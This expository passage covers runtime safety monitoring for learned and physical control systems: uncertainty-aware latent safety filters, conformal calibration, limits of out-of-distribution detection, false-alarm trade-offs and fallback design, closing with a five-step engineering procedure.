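Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on images of a small car, with no examples of the car entering a certain dangerous region. When the model had to predict what would happen if the car drove in, it produced a normal-looking image of the car somewhere else, in a safe place. A check for unusual images would have missed this error.

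The filter therefore checks the transition. Several networks learn to predict the next state from the current state and action, and the filter measures how much their predictions disagree. The measure ignores randomness on which the networks agree, because a situation can be noisy but familiar. Conformal prediction on held-out recordings sets a threshold for normal disagreement. The filter treats any imagined transition above the threshold as a failure, like a collision, and looks for actions that avoid both. It can steer the robot away from unfamiliar situations before they arise, whereas an ordinary detector would sound an alarm once the robot was already in one.

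In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The results over 1,000 starting positions were:

| Filter | Succeeded | Toppled the stack | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty, including noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |

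The disagreement filter halved the failure rate, but a fifth of attempts still failed. The version that also treated noise as a sign of danger was slightly safer but much less useful.

The threshold also had a large effect. In tests with the simulated car, the calibrated filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter correctly classified only 43% of unsafe states.

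Conformal calibration limits how often the filter rejects familiar situations, but it does not guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones, because the calibration data contain none. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the model can be wrong even in familiar situations. Networks trained on the same recordings can also all make the same mistake.

### What monitoring cannot do

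Data from a system's operation can't reveal a model error that only affects conditions the system never encounters. For example, a million kilometres of monitoring on dry roads provides no evidence about whether the model is correct on ice. The same problem arises for a safe exploration algorithm at the edge of its certified region.

Every monitor also has its own model class. ModelPlex assumes that sensor error is bounded, the monitor from Henzinger and colleagues assumes that the state is fully visible, and conformal calibration assumes that new recordings resemble the old ones. A second monitor could check some of these assumptions, but it would have assumptions too.

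Detectors of unfamiliar data learn only from familiar examples but must recognise unfamiliar ones of any kind. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues proved that no learning method can do this in every case, for instance when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. If black ice looks exactly like a wet road to a car's camera, more training on wet roads will not help the car tell them apart. The paper also identifies restricted settings in which detection can be learned.

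False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. A detector that checks ten times a second and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary moments will raise a false alarm about every ten seconds, and its users will soon switch it off. An e-process with $\delta = 0.01$ has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over a car's whole life, but a fleet of 1,000 cars could still average up to ten false alarms over that time. Lowering the chance for the whole fleet to 1% requires $\delta = 0.00001$ for each car, which makes real alarms take 2.5 times as long.

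An alarm may also be correct but harmless to ignore. If a coin lands heads 60.5% of the time and the class contains only whole percentages, an ideal monitor will reject the class after about 88,000 flips, although the error is only half a percentage point. Testing for the loss of the safety margin is often better than testing for any departure from the model. For the car, the monitor could test whether the brakes still deliver at least 7 m/s², slightly more than the 6.67 m/s² needed to stop in time. Brakes that had weakened from 8 to 7.8 m/s² would then cause no alarm.

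The fallback has to be safe under the conditions that contradicted the model. Opening the drain will not help if the tank is filling because the drain is blocked, and braking harder will not help if a car detects ice because its brakes are barely slowing it. A fallback is more likely to work if it acts earlier and relies less on favorable conditions. Braking at 3 m/s², a car needs 67 m to stop from 20 m/s but only 17 m from 10 m/s, so slowing down at the first sign of ice helps more than an emergency stop later.

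The alarm must also come while recovery is still possible. If a push is stronger than the balancing robot's motor can overcome, detecting it won't keep the robot upright. Designs with input-to-state safety margins can limit how far a system drifts while the monitor gathers evidence, if the controller can apply enough force.

### A procedure for practice

Engineers who want to rely on a formal guarantee can turn these points into a sequence of steps:

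1. List the assumptions, including those about sensors, timing and unverified software. For each one, write down what measurement would show that it is false. If there is none, as with the tank's constantly biased sensor, add an independent measurement or treat the assumption as unmonitored.
2. Measure the margin for each assumption, and for combinations of them. Weak brakes and a delayed response, for example, use up the same spare road.
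3. Perturb the model beyond those margins in simulation. Change several numbers together, and also change the form of the model, for example by adding a lag or a kind of road user that the original leaves out. Record which errors the monitor detects, how long it takes and how much margin is left by then.
4. Choose precursors that respond before the margin is gone. Set the false-alarm rate for the whole fleet, and use the detection-delay formula to estimate how many accidents would happen before an alarm. If that number is unacceptable, find a faster precursor or operate with a larger margin.
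5. Rehearse the fallback under the same faults that trigger the alarm, starting from the worst state in which the alarm could sound. Include the case in which no candidate model remains, and decide in advance who may put the system back into service and what evidence they need.
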